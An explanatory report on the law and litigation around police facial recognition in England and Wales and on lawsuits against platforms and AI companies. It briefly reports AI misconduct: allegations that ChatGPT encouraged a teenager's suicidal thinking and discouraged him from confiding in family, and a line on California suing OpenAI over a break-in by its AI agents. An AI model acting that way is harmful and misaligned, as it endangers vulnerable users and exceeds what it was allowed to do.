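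A dispute over police force mergers may also delay legislation on facial recognition. The white paper includes plans to merge many of the 43 forces in England and Wales, which 29 elected police and crime commissioners oppose. Shaw (2026), in *Cooke's Recipe for Police Reform*, reported that the Prime Minister was believed to be lukewarm about the mergers. Shaw also saw no prospect yet of the legislation they need, and a general election in 2028 could stop them. If ministers want mergers and facial recognition in the same bill, both could be delayed, but ministers could avoid this by legislating for facial recognition first.

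### The dispute over sequence

Civil liberties groups welcomed the promise of a law but objected that the cameras were already in use. Liberty, which supported the Bridges case, said safeguards "should have been in place before they were ever introduced" to town centres and high streets. Big Brother Watch's *Civil Liberties Risks to Watch For in the King's Speech* (2026) described the previous decade as one of police "experimenting on the public" and asked for a law that would limit police use to the most serious cases. StopWatch, which campaigns on stop and search, said law enforcement agencies had repeatedly introduced biometric surveillance first and looked for a legal justification later.

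The Home Office disputes that there was no law, holding that common law powers and data protection, human rights and equality legislation already allow and limit police use. It concedes that the result is complex and hard for officers and the public to understand, according to *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use*, a summary by techUK, the technology industry's trade association. In its November announcement, the government called existing law a "patchwork".

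These positions conflict less than they seem to. The High Court, the Court of Appeal and the ICO all accepted that existing law applied, but it did not settle in advance how serious an offence had to be or how many people the police could put on a watchlist. Forces made those choices themselves, and anyone who objected had to go to court afterwards. Liberty's complaint is about who made the choices, so it stands even if every deployment was lawful.

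The two sides also want different things from a new law. Big Brother Watch wants it to restrict the technology. In a statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics, Facial Recognition and Similar Technologies in Law Enforcement* (2025), ministers wrote that they wanted to "support its adoption with a clearer legal framework". Ministers have already spent £11 million on tripling the number of LFR vans available to forces. By the time Parliament debates limits, more forces will have equipment, trained staff and a reason to oppose strict ones, which is the kind of dependence Collingridge warned of.

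There are reasonable arguments for allowing some use before the rules are complete. Legislators who have seen a technology in operation are likely to write better rules, and a detailed statute can go out of date quickly. To deal with the second problem, Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, proposed a layered approach. An Act would set out general rules, oversight and key safeguards, and secondary legislation, which ministers can change more easily, would contain the detail for specific technologies. Parliament could have passed the general part years ago and left the rest until it knew more. The drawback is that Parliament examines secondary legislation less closely. Webster's question about what belongs in the Act therefore has practical importance, because a later minister could relax the limits on watchlists and locations with little debate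 if they were all in secondary legislation.

The argument for learning through use also depends on the police gathering useful evidence. The ICO explained in 2019 why arrests alone were not enough evidence. Seven years later, ministers defended LFR mainly with arrests and the Croydon crime figures, which lacked a comparison area. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing who supported the new laws, said that LFR "had a difficult start" and that the consultation was "absolutely necessary". The consultation took place nine years after the first deployment, though nothing about the technology had prevented an earlier one.

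### Regulators with stronger powers

Under the Privacy Act 2020, New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner can issue a code of practice without waiting for parliament. The code can change how the Act's principles apply to a particular activity, and breaching it counts as breaching the principles. The ICO has no equivalent power and can prepare a statutory code on a new subject only if ministers first make regulations requiring it to.

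In February 2024 a supermarket group, Foodstuffs North Island, began a trial of live facial recognition in 25 stores to spot people with a record of violence or other serious misconduct. The Commissioner opened an inquiry while it was running and found in June 2025 that the trial had complied with the Act, largely because of its safeguards. For example, the system deleted nearly all images almost immediately, and two trained staff had to confirm each match. The company also commissioned an evaluation, which compared the trial stores with others and estimated that the technology reduced serious harmful behaviour by 16%. That is better evidence than British ministers have offered for Croydon, although a supermarket's results may not apply to policing.

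New Zealand's Biometric Processing Privacy Code came into force in November 2025, and organisations already using biometrics had until August 2026 to comply. Before collecting biometric data, an organisation must have grounds to believe that the method will work, that no less intrusive alternative would work as well, and that the benefit is proportionate to the privacy risk. The ICO had set much the same tests for British police in 2019. New Zealand's regulator made such tests binding about two years after announcing that it would draft a code. It announced this before the supermarket trial began, so the trial did not cause the code, though it may have influenced the final text. It is too early to tell whether the code has changed how companies behave.

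An order can work much faster than a code. On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy through ChatGPT, with immediate effect. It relied on the EU's general data protection law because no law specific to chatbots was in force. OpenAI blocked Italian users within days. The Garante then listed the changes it required, and on 28 April OpenAI restored the service with a fuller privacy notice, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data for training. This is an unusually clear case of a regulator causing a change, because OpenAI did what was required within a month and regained access to the market.

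The order left open whether OpenAI had been entitled to train its models on personal data. In December 2024 the Garante fined the company €15 million, partly on the ground that it had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a proper legal basis. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The urgent order had changed the product because OpenAI chose to comply with it, but the attempt to punish the company's past conduct failed after three years.

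British orders have also had mixed results. In February 2024 the ICO ordered Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres, to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to check staff attendance. The company operated in Britain and could use key cards instead. Clearview AI, an American company, was harder to act against. It had built a searchable database from billions of photographs on the internet and sold it to police and other agencies abroad. In May 2022 the ICO fined it about £7.5 million and ordered it to delete the data of UK residents.

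A tribunal overturned both measures in October 2023, holding that the ICO had no jurisdiction because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement and national security bodies. In October 2025, more than three years after the ICO's order, the Upper Tribunal reversed the decision on jurisdiction and sent the case back for a ruling on the substance.

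## Court challenges to police facial recognition

Courts in England and Wales have ruled on police use of live facial recognition (LFR) in two cases. Edward Bridges won an appeal against South Wales Police in 2020, and Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo lost to the Metropolitan Police in 2026. Both cases depended largely on whether the rules for using the cameras were clear enough to count as law.

### The legality test

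Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. A public authority may interfere with it only if the interference is "in accordance with the law" and necessary for an aim such as preventing crime. Judges decide whether the interference is in accordance with the law before they consider whether it is necessary. The High Court summarised the first requirement in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026). The police need a legal power to act. Their rules must be accessible, so that people can find and understand them, and foreseeable, so that people can tell within reason when and on what conditions the police may use the power. The rules must also guard against arbitrary decisions, which rest on "whim, caprice, malice or predilection". The more intrusive the method, the more precise the rules must be.

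Two cases on stop and search show the difference between a broad power and an arbitrary one. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against a British counter-terrorism power that let officers search people on a hunch. Five years later the UK Supreme Court accepted a power to search people for knives without suspecting them individually. Whoever authorised the searches needed evidence that they were necessary, had to limit them to a defined area and period, and had to record the reasons.

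In the Bridges case, the High Court held that the police can use live facial recognition without a specific statute. They have a common law power to collect information to prevent crime, and they need a statute only for physically intrusive methods, such as taking fingerprints or entering a home. Live facial recognition involves no contact. A force's published policy can therefore supply much of the "law" that Article 8 requires, provided the policy fits within a wider legal framework and a court can enforce it. So a force that loses in court can often fix the problem by rewriting its policy.

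### Bridges v South Wales Police

On 21 December 2017 South Wales Police parked an LFR van in a Cardiff shopping street. One of its watchlists held 536 suspects, in effect everyone the force suspected of a crime in its area. Bridges said he was within ten feet of the van before he knew about the cameras. He was also near a second deployment at a defence trade fair in March 2018. He was not on a watchlist at either deployment, and the force did not dispute that its cameras had captured him.

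The High Court dismissed his claim in September 2019. It accepted that scanning a face interferes with private life even if the software deletes the data almost at once, a finding that allows ordinary passers-by to bring such claims. But it considered the Data Protection Act, the surveillance camera code and the force's policies, taken together, an adequate legal framework. It saw no need for the rules to specify which offences could put someone on a watchlist.

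In August 2020 the Court of Appeal unanimously reversed much of this decision. According to its *Press Summary* (2020), Bridges won on three of his five grounds. The main one was legality, because South Wales Police's policies left too much to the discretion of individual officers. The force could add people to a watchlist under a category for "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean almost anyone, and none of its documents contained criteria for choosing locations.

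The second successful ground concerned the force's data protection impact assessment, the document in which an organisation examines the risks of using personal data. The force had written it on the assumption that LFR did not infringe Article 8, so the assessment failed once the court found an infringement. The third ground concerned the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect different groups. The High Court had excused the force because nobody had suggested that the software might be biased when the force began its trial of LFR. The Court of Appeal held that the force should have taken reasonable steps to find out, though it said there was no clear evidence of bias.

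Bridges lost on proportionality. The judges weighed the potentially great benefits of LFR against its minor effect on him, and held that this effect did not become weightier because other people shared it. Panopticon's *Key points from the Bridges facial recognition appeal* quotes their statement that the balance was "not a question of simple multiplication". This reasoning makes proportionality a difficult argument for any passer-by, because much of the objection to LFR concerns its scale, and a claimant gains little by showing that the cameras scanned half a million people rather than five hundred. Bridges also lost on whether the force had an appropriate policy document. The Court of Appeal held that the High Court had been right to leave this undecided, because both deployments took place before the Act requiring such a document came into force.

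The court formally declared that the force had acted unlawfully, but did not order it to stop using LFR. It also declined to design a new policy. In the High Court, Bridges's lawyers had suggested limits such as using LFR only where police had reason to think the people they sought might be present, and restricting the watchlist to serious criminals at large. Neither court considered these limits necessary. Panopticon pointed out at the time that nothing in principle prevented police from using the technology once they had tightened their documents. South Wales Police did not appeal.

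### The Metropolitan Police's 2024 policy

The Metropolitan Police began routine use of live facial recognition (LFR) seven months before the Bridges appeal judgment and kept its original policy documents for another four years. Yeung's *The use of live FRT by British police* reports that in January 2024 a House of Lords committee warned the Home Secretary that police use of LFR still lacked a clear legal foundation. The force published a new policy on 11 September 2024.

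The policy now allows officers to use LFR in only three situations. The first is at a hotspot for crime or missing persons. The second is in a security operation, either to protect critical national infrastructure or at a public event where intelligence points to a threat to public safety. The force used LFR on this basis at Heathrow Airport and the Notting Hill Carnival in 2025. The third is at a place where specific intelligence suggests an eligible person is likely to be.

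Each use case has its own list of people officers may look for. At a crime hotspot, the list includes local people suspected of the types of crime common there, suspects in serious crimes, people wanted by the courts, and certain people under court orders or public protection supervision. An officer must apply in writing to a more senior authorising officer and attach assessments of the effects on the community, equality and data protection.

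The authorising officer then assesses proportionality in three stages. The officer first considers whether the deployment is likely to achieve its aim, and then whether a less intrusive method would also work. If one would, the officer must refuse the deployment. Finally, the officer considers whether the benefits justify the interference with people's rights. The policy is stricter than the Bridges judgment at this last stage, because it states that LFR is less likely to be proportionate the more people it affects.

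| Defect found in South Wales, 2020 | Metropolitan Police policy, 2024 | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| No clear limit on who went on a watchlist | Eligible categories for each use case | The eleven hotspot offence types range from terrorism to theft |
| No criteria for location | Hotspots, security operations or specific intelligence | Hotspots cover at least a quarter of each police district |
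| Impact assessment assumed no breach of Article 8 | Officers must treat Article 8 as relevant whenever someone passes the cameras | The force assesses its own deployments |
| No proper enquiry into bias | Equality impact assessment; laboratory tests of the software in 2023 | No court has ruled on whether these satisfy the equality duty |

The definition of a crime hotspot is precise but broad. The force divides London into hexagons 400 metres across and scores each one on the number, seriousness and frequency of crimes over three years. A hexagon qualifies if its crime rate is in the top quarter for its police district, so a quarter of every district will always qualify, however little crime the district has. The policy also includes areas where crime is rising fastest, so half of each district could qualify if the two groups never overlapped.

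The criteria also allowed long watchlists. South Wales Police's lists in the Bridges case held 400 to 800 people. In the first eight months of the new London policy, the average list held 15,537, according to an analysis by the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the official equality watchdog.

The lawsuit's role in these changes is uncertain. In *Facial recognition fight*, Big Brother Watch, the campaign group Carlo directs, credits the case with "meaningful change" and says the force removed broad watchlist categories, such as victims and associates of wanted people. But Holgate and Farbey noted that the force had decided on 14 March 2024 to review its policy, ten weeks before the claim began. That was three weeks after officers wrongly stopped Thompson, so the incident may have mattered more than the lawsuit. The policy still allows victims of serious crime on watchlists in some circumstances.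 The claim's clearest effect came less than two weeks after it began, when the force admitted that parts of the old policy were badly expressed and might seem more permissive than it had intended.

### Why Thompson and Carlo lost

Thompson volunteers with a group that tries to keep young Londoners out of violence. On 23 February 2024, cameras near London Bridge matched him to his brother. Police were seeking the brother for breaching bail after an allegation that he had seriously injured Thompson. Officers doubted the match but still questioned Thompson, asked for his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him when he refused. Carlo had stayed away from a protest at the King's Coronation because police planned to use live facial recognition there.

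No court ruled on whether the stop was lawful. The original claim challenged the policy in force at the time, but the police replaced it while the case was pending. Thompson and Carlo amended their claim in November 2024 to challenge the new policy. The following month they agreed to drop the original grounds in a settlement that included a payment to Thompson. In the remaining case, they accepted that the police had the power to use LFR and that the new policy was published and comprehensible, but argued that it still let officers choose to use LFR in almost any busy part of London.

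The High Court dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. The claimants had argued, among other things, that "operational experience", which officers may use alongside crime data and intelligence to identify a hotspot, was too subjective. The judges took the phrase to mean the force's collective knowledge of policing London, which officers had to apply to the specific question of whether crime in an area was in the top quarter.

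The claimants mainly argued that the policy did not connect the people sought with the place where police looked for them. A man who lived and offended in south-west London could be on a watchlist in the north-east. The force conceded that three of the five hotspot categories, including people wanted by the courts, had no link to the location. The judges replied that the other two did, and that the proportionality assessment limited every deployment. They also reasoned that adding names to a watchlist does not increase the intrusion on innocent passers-by, because the software scans their faces anyway. That is true of the scan itself, but a longer list can produce more false alerts, and Thompson complained after a false alert.

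The claimants' lawyers said the proportionality section merely restated the law. The judges disagreed because the section gave officers practical examples, such as the greater privacy people expect near a clinic or a school. They also found it "telling" that the claimants, unlike Bridges, had not named any specific missing safeguard.

### The excluded evidence

The claimants relied on Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, to show how much of London the policy covered. Utley first estimated that hotspots and the routes into them made up 85% of the city. The force objected that this included rivers, back gardens and private buildings, and put the area where it could deploy at 7.6%. Utley then looked only at roads and arrived at 62%. The last two figures are not directly comparable, because the force's is a share of all the land in London and Utley's appears to be a share of its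 roads.

The judges refused to admit Utley's reports. They reasoned that a rule can be clear or arbitrary whatever the size of the area it covers, so the percentage could not show whether officers' decisions were arbitrary. Utley also had not studied how many people passed through each area, although the claimants' case was about busy places. The force's figures showed that it had used LFR both at hotspots with 97 faces a minute and at hotspots with fewer than nine.

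The judges also ruled two of Carlo's witness statements inadmissible because they were mostly opinion or dealt with how police applied the policy in practice. They excluded a reply from the force's own witness too, and criticised both sides for exchanging evidence that strayed from the legal question. Utley's estimates would have been more relevant if the claimants had argued that the police used LFR more widely than they needed to.

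### The narrow claim

*The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) criticised how much the case left undecided. The claimants did not argue that live facial recognition was disproportionate, so the court did not consider whether the Metropolitan Police needed it. They also did not rely on the equality duty, although they suggested that the policy could concentrate cameras in areas with large ethnic minority populations. The judges accepted that a discriminatory policy would fail the legality test, but said the claimants had "no more than faintly asserted" the point. Page called this a missed opportunity.

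Tech Policy Press' *Britain's facial recognition boom runs on police policy, not statute* puts more of the blame on the court, arguing that its narrow approach made a police victory almost certain. The judges said they could decide only the legal issues the claimants had raised, a point Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues also stressed when newspapers reported the result. This explanation is convincing on proportionality and equality, because a court that ruled on arguments nobody had made would deny the other side a chance to respond.

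The claimants probably chose their grounds for tactical reasons. Bridges had lost on proportionality and won on discretion in the Court of Appeal, whose decisions bind the High Court. An equality claim would have had to contend with laboratory test results, which South Wales Police had lacked. The defendant force said the tests showed no statistically significant differences in accuracy by race or gender, and the claimants did not dispute this.

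The judges chose not to consider the fixed cameras in Croydon, saying that any discussion of their future consequences would be speculation, although the pilot there had begun three months before the hearing. In June 2026 the force announced that it would install dozens of fixed cameras in central London by the end of the year (Foot, 2026, *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition*). Page had already argued that the policy, which mainly addresses mobile deployments, would need amending for permanent ones. The judges also did not decide whether the force had reused the same watchlist in different places. They accepted that it might have, but regarded this as a question about how officers applied the policy, which the claim did not cover.

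Carlo said on the day of the judgment that she and Thompson planned to appeal, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*. Big Brother Watch began raising money for the appeal. The policy remains lawful on the points the claimants argued unless a higher court overturns the ruling.

### The Detroit settlement

An American lawsuit produced more specific rules without a judgment. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at his home for a watch theft he had not committed. They had run a blurred image from a shop's security camera through facial recognition software, which suggested his old driving licence photograph as a match. A security contractor who had not seen the theft then picked him out of a set of photographs. Williams sued in 2021 and settled with the city in June 2024 for $300,000 and binding rules.

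Under the settlement, Detroit police may not arrest anyone solely because of a facial recognition result. They also may not show a witness a suspect's photograph based on such a result alone, because the witness could easily choose someone who merely looks like the culprit. The department had to train its officers and review past cases in which it had used the technology to obtain arrest warrants. A federal court can enforce the terms for four years.

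The London policy similarly says that a live facial recognition alert alone should not be grounds for an arrest. But the Metropolitan Police wrote that rule and can change it, whereas Detroit must honour an agreement with Williams, the man it wrongly arrested. Williams could also bargain for rules that a judge might never have ordered. However, the settlement is temporary, binds only one police department, and sets no precedent for other cities. It also covers searches of stored images after a crime, not the scanning of crowds.

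### What the rulings achieved

Bridges had the wider effect of the two British cases. The declaration applied only to South Wales Police, but the court's reasoning applies to every force in England and Wales. A policy with no criteria for watchlists or locations would now be unlikely to survive a challenge. London's policy is much clearer than the one the court found inadequate in Bridges. It gives passers-by a better idea of when police may scan them, and gives a future claimant definite rules to hold the force to.

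The rulings did little to limit the scale of use. The Metropolitan Police scanned 4.2 million faces in 2025, according to Big Brother Watch. That is about eight times as many as South Wales Police may have scanned in the two years at issue in Bridges. Neither court set a numerical limit, though use might have grown faster without the litigation. A police victory can also encourage expansion. Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police commissioner, called the 2026 judgment an "important victory for public safety" and announced the central London cameras two months later.

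Litigation was also slow. Bridges waited 32 months from the first deployment to the appeal judgment, and the next ruling came five years and eight months later. The High Court then examined one force's policy, so people who object to another force's rules would have to bring a new case. Gikay's *Regulating use by law enforcement authorities of live facial recognition technology* proposed national legal rules on watchlists and on where, when and in what circumstances police may deploy. Judges cannot write such rules, and the Court of Appeal accepted that local policies could be enough. The statutory code that the Home Office promised in November 2026 could set the same minimum for every force, and the police could not rewrite it.

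## Lawsuits against platforms and AI companies

In lawsuits against private companies, judges have to decide how rules developed for cars, medicines or printed books apply to a social network or a chatbot.

### Old laws applied to new services

A claimant in negligence must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Product liability can be easier to prove, because in many US states a company is liable for a defective design even if it was careful, but the claimant first has to persuade the court that an app counts as a product. Consumer protection statutes ban unfair and deceptive practices and let state attorneys general seek a penalty for each violation. They suit cases about false safety promises, because the state has to prove that the company misled people but does not have to prove that it made anyone ill.

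In a copyright case, the owner of a work must show that the company copied it. In the United States, the company can argue that the copying was fair use, which depends largely on how much the new use differs from the original and whether it harms the original's market.

Attorneys general have also used public nuisance, a doctrine that lets a court order a defendant to stop and repair harm to a whole community. New Mexico's courts had previously applied it to a dance hall, a horse corral and a sewage plant that contaminated groundwater. California also used general law against a frontier AI company when it sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a break-in by the company's AI agents.

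### Section 230 and claims about design

For most of their history, American platforms had a strong defence against such claims. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of something another person posted. Under the test courts commonly use, a claim fails if the defendant is an online service, the claim treats it as a publisher, and someone else supplied the information. The claim often fails before the company has to hand over internal documents, so Section 230 protected platforms from disclosure as well as from damages.

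Claimants try to avoid Section 230 by suing over a product's design instead of its content. In *Lemmon v Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed a claim over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, which the claimants said had encouraged reckless driving. Snap had built the filter, and its duty to design a safe product did not depend on what anyone posted. In *Anderson v TikTok* (2024), another appeals court went further. TikTok's algorithm had recommended a "Blackout Challenge" video to a ten-year-old girl, who died attempting it. The court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, although a user had made the video. That reasoning weakens Section 230 but gives platforms a different defence, because the First Amendment protects a company's own expression.

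When the New Mexico Department of Justice sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, it avoided suing the company as a publisher. The judge accepted this approach in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). But he later refused to order changes to Meta's recommendation algorithms, partly because doing so would probably violate Section 230. Section 230 can therefore limit what a court orders even when it does not block the claim.

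### The Los Angeles verdict

The first jury to decide a personal injury claim over social media addiction heard the case of K.G.M., a 20-year-old Californian. She told the court that she began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, according to The Washington Times (2026). Her lawyers argued that features such as autoplay had kept her on the platforms and worsened her mental health. The Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube asked the jury whether the company was negligent in "the design or operation" of its service, and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. It also asked whether YouTube should have known that the service was likely to be dangerous to a minor.

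On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. It awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta, and punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. The jurors split 10–2 on questions about negligence, according to the Daily Journal's *Punitive damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict*. The judge refused both companies a new trial in June, and both appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The jury did not order either company to change its product. The appeals leave open whether autoplay can be separated from the videos it plays, a question that matters to thousands of similar claims.

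### New Mexico v Meta

New Mexico's case, filed in December 2023, revealed much more about what Meta knew. The state's evidence included an internal report from 2018 that described autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications as "addictive-like". In June 2019, Meta staff found that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to groomers were teenagers. In October 2020, an employee wrote that a feature that suggested people a user might know was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules. An internal presentation from August 2022 reported that 18.3% of teenage Instagram users showed signs of problematic use over one week.

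In March 2026, the jury found that Meta had committed 75,000 consumer protection violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total. After a second phase without a jury, the judge ruled in August that Meta had contributed substantially to a public nuisance and ordered it to pay a further $567 million into a fund, mostly for treatment. The state had sought $3.7 billion, according to Claims Journal's *New Mexico Seeks $3.7B, Changes to Meta Platforms in Youth Harm Trial* (2026). The judge cut the state's 15-year plan to five years and reduced the amount to account for the part other platforms had played.

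The finding on causation is less secure than the documentary evidence. The judge relied partly on an expert's estimate that 21% of New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 with a mental health concern would not have had one without social media. The estimate used a 2023 survey, adjusted for other factors the survey recorded, and covered all social media rather than Meta's platforms alone. A survey taken at one time cannot easily show whether social media made children unhappy or whether children who were already unhappy turned to it. Meta's experts argued that research had not definitively established a causal link, but the judge considered their approach too restrictive. A civil court needs only to find causation more likely than not, so the scientific question remains open even though the ruling establishes Meta's liability, subject to appeal.

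The judge ordered some product changes and refused others:

| Ordered for users under 18 in New Mexico | Refused |
|---|---|
| At most 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined | An end to autoplay and infinite scroll |
| No push notifications at night or in school hours, with exceptions for messages from connections and urgent alerts | Changes to recommendation algorithms |
| "Like" counts hidden unless a parent agrees | Mandatory age checks using new identification or a judge's ruling |
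| No romantic or sexualised conversations with Meta's AI chatbots | An independent child safety monitor |

The judge's reasons for refusing often had little to do with whether a feature was harmful. He agreed that autoplay and infinite scroll facilitated addictive use, but thought that banning them at Meta alone would send users to its competitors. He also believed he could not order Meta to gather the information it needed to check the ages of under-13s, because a federal children's privacy law restricts the collection of their data. He left these problems to legislators and regulators. Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, called the judgment "historic" but complained that decades-old laws still limited his office, local radio station KANW (2026) reported. The order covers one state and sets no deadline for introducing the features, and Meta said it would appeal, according to PBS's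 *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*.

### The states' settlement

A larger group of states obtained by agreement some of what the New Mexico judge would not order. Twenty-nine of them had sued Meta in federal court in October 2023, after an investigation prompted by press reports in 2021. They alleged that the company had misled the public about addictive features and collected young children's data without parental consent. Bansal (2026) explained in *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* that the jury would only advise the judge, who would make the final ruling. The states suggested a penalty of $1.4 trillion, which the judge called unreasonable, and Meta suggested $4 million, which she said was "not even a slap on the hand", according to Law360's *Judge Decries 'Extreme' Penalty Bids In Social Media MDL*.

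The trial opened on 18 August 2026. Eight days later, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and the judge approved the deal the same day. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion. The terms include a daily time limit, automatic pauses and a block on access from midnight to 6 a.m., and most must last at least ten years, according to News From The States. Courts can enforce them (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). If Meta paid the full $17.1 billion in equal annual payments over ten years, each payment would be less than 1% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

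The settlement also addresses the competitive problem that troubled the New Mexico judge. Meta will pay about 30% of the money, and tighten its daily limit further, only if TikTok and YouTube adopt comparable measures, including a one-hour limit for young users. This gives the states a financial reason to press those companies. But neither company signed the agreement, and Meta would save about $5 billion if they refused to adopt the measures. The settlement produced no ruling on whether Meta had broken the law, and thousands of suits by families and school districts continue, according to *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) by EPIC, an American privacy group.

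### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

Section 230 fits chatbots less well than social networks, because the company's own model generates the words. The first prominent chatbot case was *Garcia v Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with fictional personas on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October, alleging negligence, defective design and a failure to warn.

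The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims proceed. The judge declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, and allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product in her claims about its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 without publishing the terms. No court decided whether the app had caused the death or whether a chatbot's output counts as speech.

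Character.AI announced new safety measures on the day Garcia sued, including a notice that directed users who mentioned suicide to a crisis line. It later added a separate model for teenagers and activity reports for parents. Its largest change came in November 2025, 13 months after the lawsuit began, when it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

ChatGPT changed more quickly after the filing of *Raine v OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued in August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that he had misused the product and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In late September the company introduced parental controls, which let parents set quiet hours and receive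 an alert if its systems detected acute distress. In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages so that it could apply stricter settings to teenagers. The case was still pending in early 2026, with OpenAI's legal responsibility for the death undecided.

### Copyright and training data

The copyright cases concern how companies obtained material to train their models, and the rulings have been narrower than the headlines suggest. In *Bartz v Anthropic*, three authors sued the developer of the Claude models in August 2024. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, as was scanning printed copies the company had bought. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies to build a permanent library, and he ruled that this was not fair use.

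Facing a trial on damages for the pirated books, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 eligible works, and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement received final approval in July 2026, as The Rio Times reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). It covered past conduct, gave Anthropic no licence for future training and did not release claims over what its models produce. Because the parties settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's view that training is fair use. Two days after Alsup's ruling, a second Californian judge ruled for Meta on the evidence before him, but thought that training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal.

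Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, sued ROSS Intelligence in 2020 for using Westlaw's case summaries to train a competing search tool. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this was not fair use. The court distinguished the search tool from generative AI, which leaves open whether training generative AI on copyrighted work is fair use. ROSS had closed in early 2021, more than five years before the ruling, blaming the cost of the lawsuit.

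In Britain, Getty Images sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion in January 2023. During the trial in June 2025, Getty dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in the UK, so the High Court never decided whether training a model in Britain on copyrighted pictures is lawful. Getty also dropped its claim about the images users generated, partly because Stability had blocked the prompts in question. In November 2025, the court ruled that the model was not itself an infringing copy because it did not store Getty's photographs, though Getty won a small trademark claim over its watermark appearing in some images. The court gave Getty permission to appeal on whether a model can be an infringing copy.

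### How long the cases took

The table counts months from the date in the second column. Gradual harm, unlike a death, has no clear date, so the count for K.G.M.'s case starts with her first use of Instagram, and the counts for the two state cases start with internal evidence that Meta knew of a problem.

| Case | Start date | Months to filing | Months to outcome | Months to changed conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
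| K.G.M. v Meta and YouTube | About 2015 | About 100 | About 130 (verdict) | None ordered |
| New Mexico v Meta | June 2019 | 54 | 86 (final judgment) | 63 (Teen Accounts) |
| States v Meta | 2018 | About 65 | About 100 (settlement) | About 75 (Teen Accounts) |
| Garcia v Character Technologies | February 2024 | 8 | 22 (settlement) | 8 (crisis notices); 21 (limits on under-18s) |
| Raine v OpenAI | April 2025 | 5 | Pending in early 2026 | 6 (parental controls) |
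| Bartz v Anthropic | June 2021 | 38 | 61 (settlement approved) | 32 (buying printed books) |
| Getty v Stability AI | August 2022 | 5 | 38 (High Court ruling) | At most 34 (blocked prompts) |
| Thomson Reuters v ROSS | About late 2017 | About 30 | About 105 (appeal ruling) | About 40 (closure) |

In every completed case in the table except K.G.M., where the verdict ordered no change, the defendant changed some of its conduct before the final outcome. If the lawsuits caused these changes, they did so mainly through the prospect of losing or through publicity, rather than through a court order.

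### What litigation is good for

Disclosure is probably the best argument for litigation. A voluntary commitment lets a company choose what to publish, but a court can compel it to produce documents and its executives to testify under oath. Meta's public reports counted violations that its own systems had detected, and the New Mexico judge found that they did not adequately inform users of the risks. Meta's internal figures on groomers and problematic use were much more informative, but they were four to seven years old by the time of the trial. A regulator with the power to demand documents could have obtained them sooner.

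Lawsuits can also compensate people for past harm, which a new code of practice cannot do, but they have done so unevenly. K.G.M. won $6 million, but she was one of more than 1,600 plaintiffs in her group of cases, according to Legal Reader's *California Jury Finds Meta, YouTube Liable for Social Media Addiction* (2026). The money from the states' settlement goes to governments. The size of an award is also hard to predict from the harm. In October 2026, another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a separate case about deceptive trade practices, and wrote that the state was entitled to closer to $220 billion, according to the Rio Grande Sun's *NM Judge Orders Meta to Pay State $25B* (2026). The $25 billion award is larger than the entire settlement with 47 states over harm to children.

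Companies can avoid both disclosure and precedent by settling. TikTok and Snap settled with K.G.M. for undisclosed sums before her trial. Meta settled a school district's case in May 2026, so its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and other leaders did not have to testify at the trial due in June (Claims Journal, 2026). Zuckerberg had already testified in Los Angeles. Defendants have most reason to settle the cases they expect to lose or that would reveal the most, so the remaining judgments are not a fair sample of the harm.

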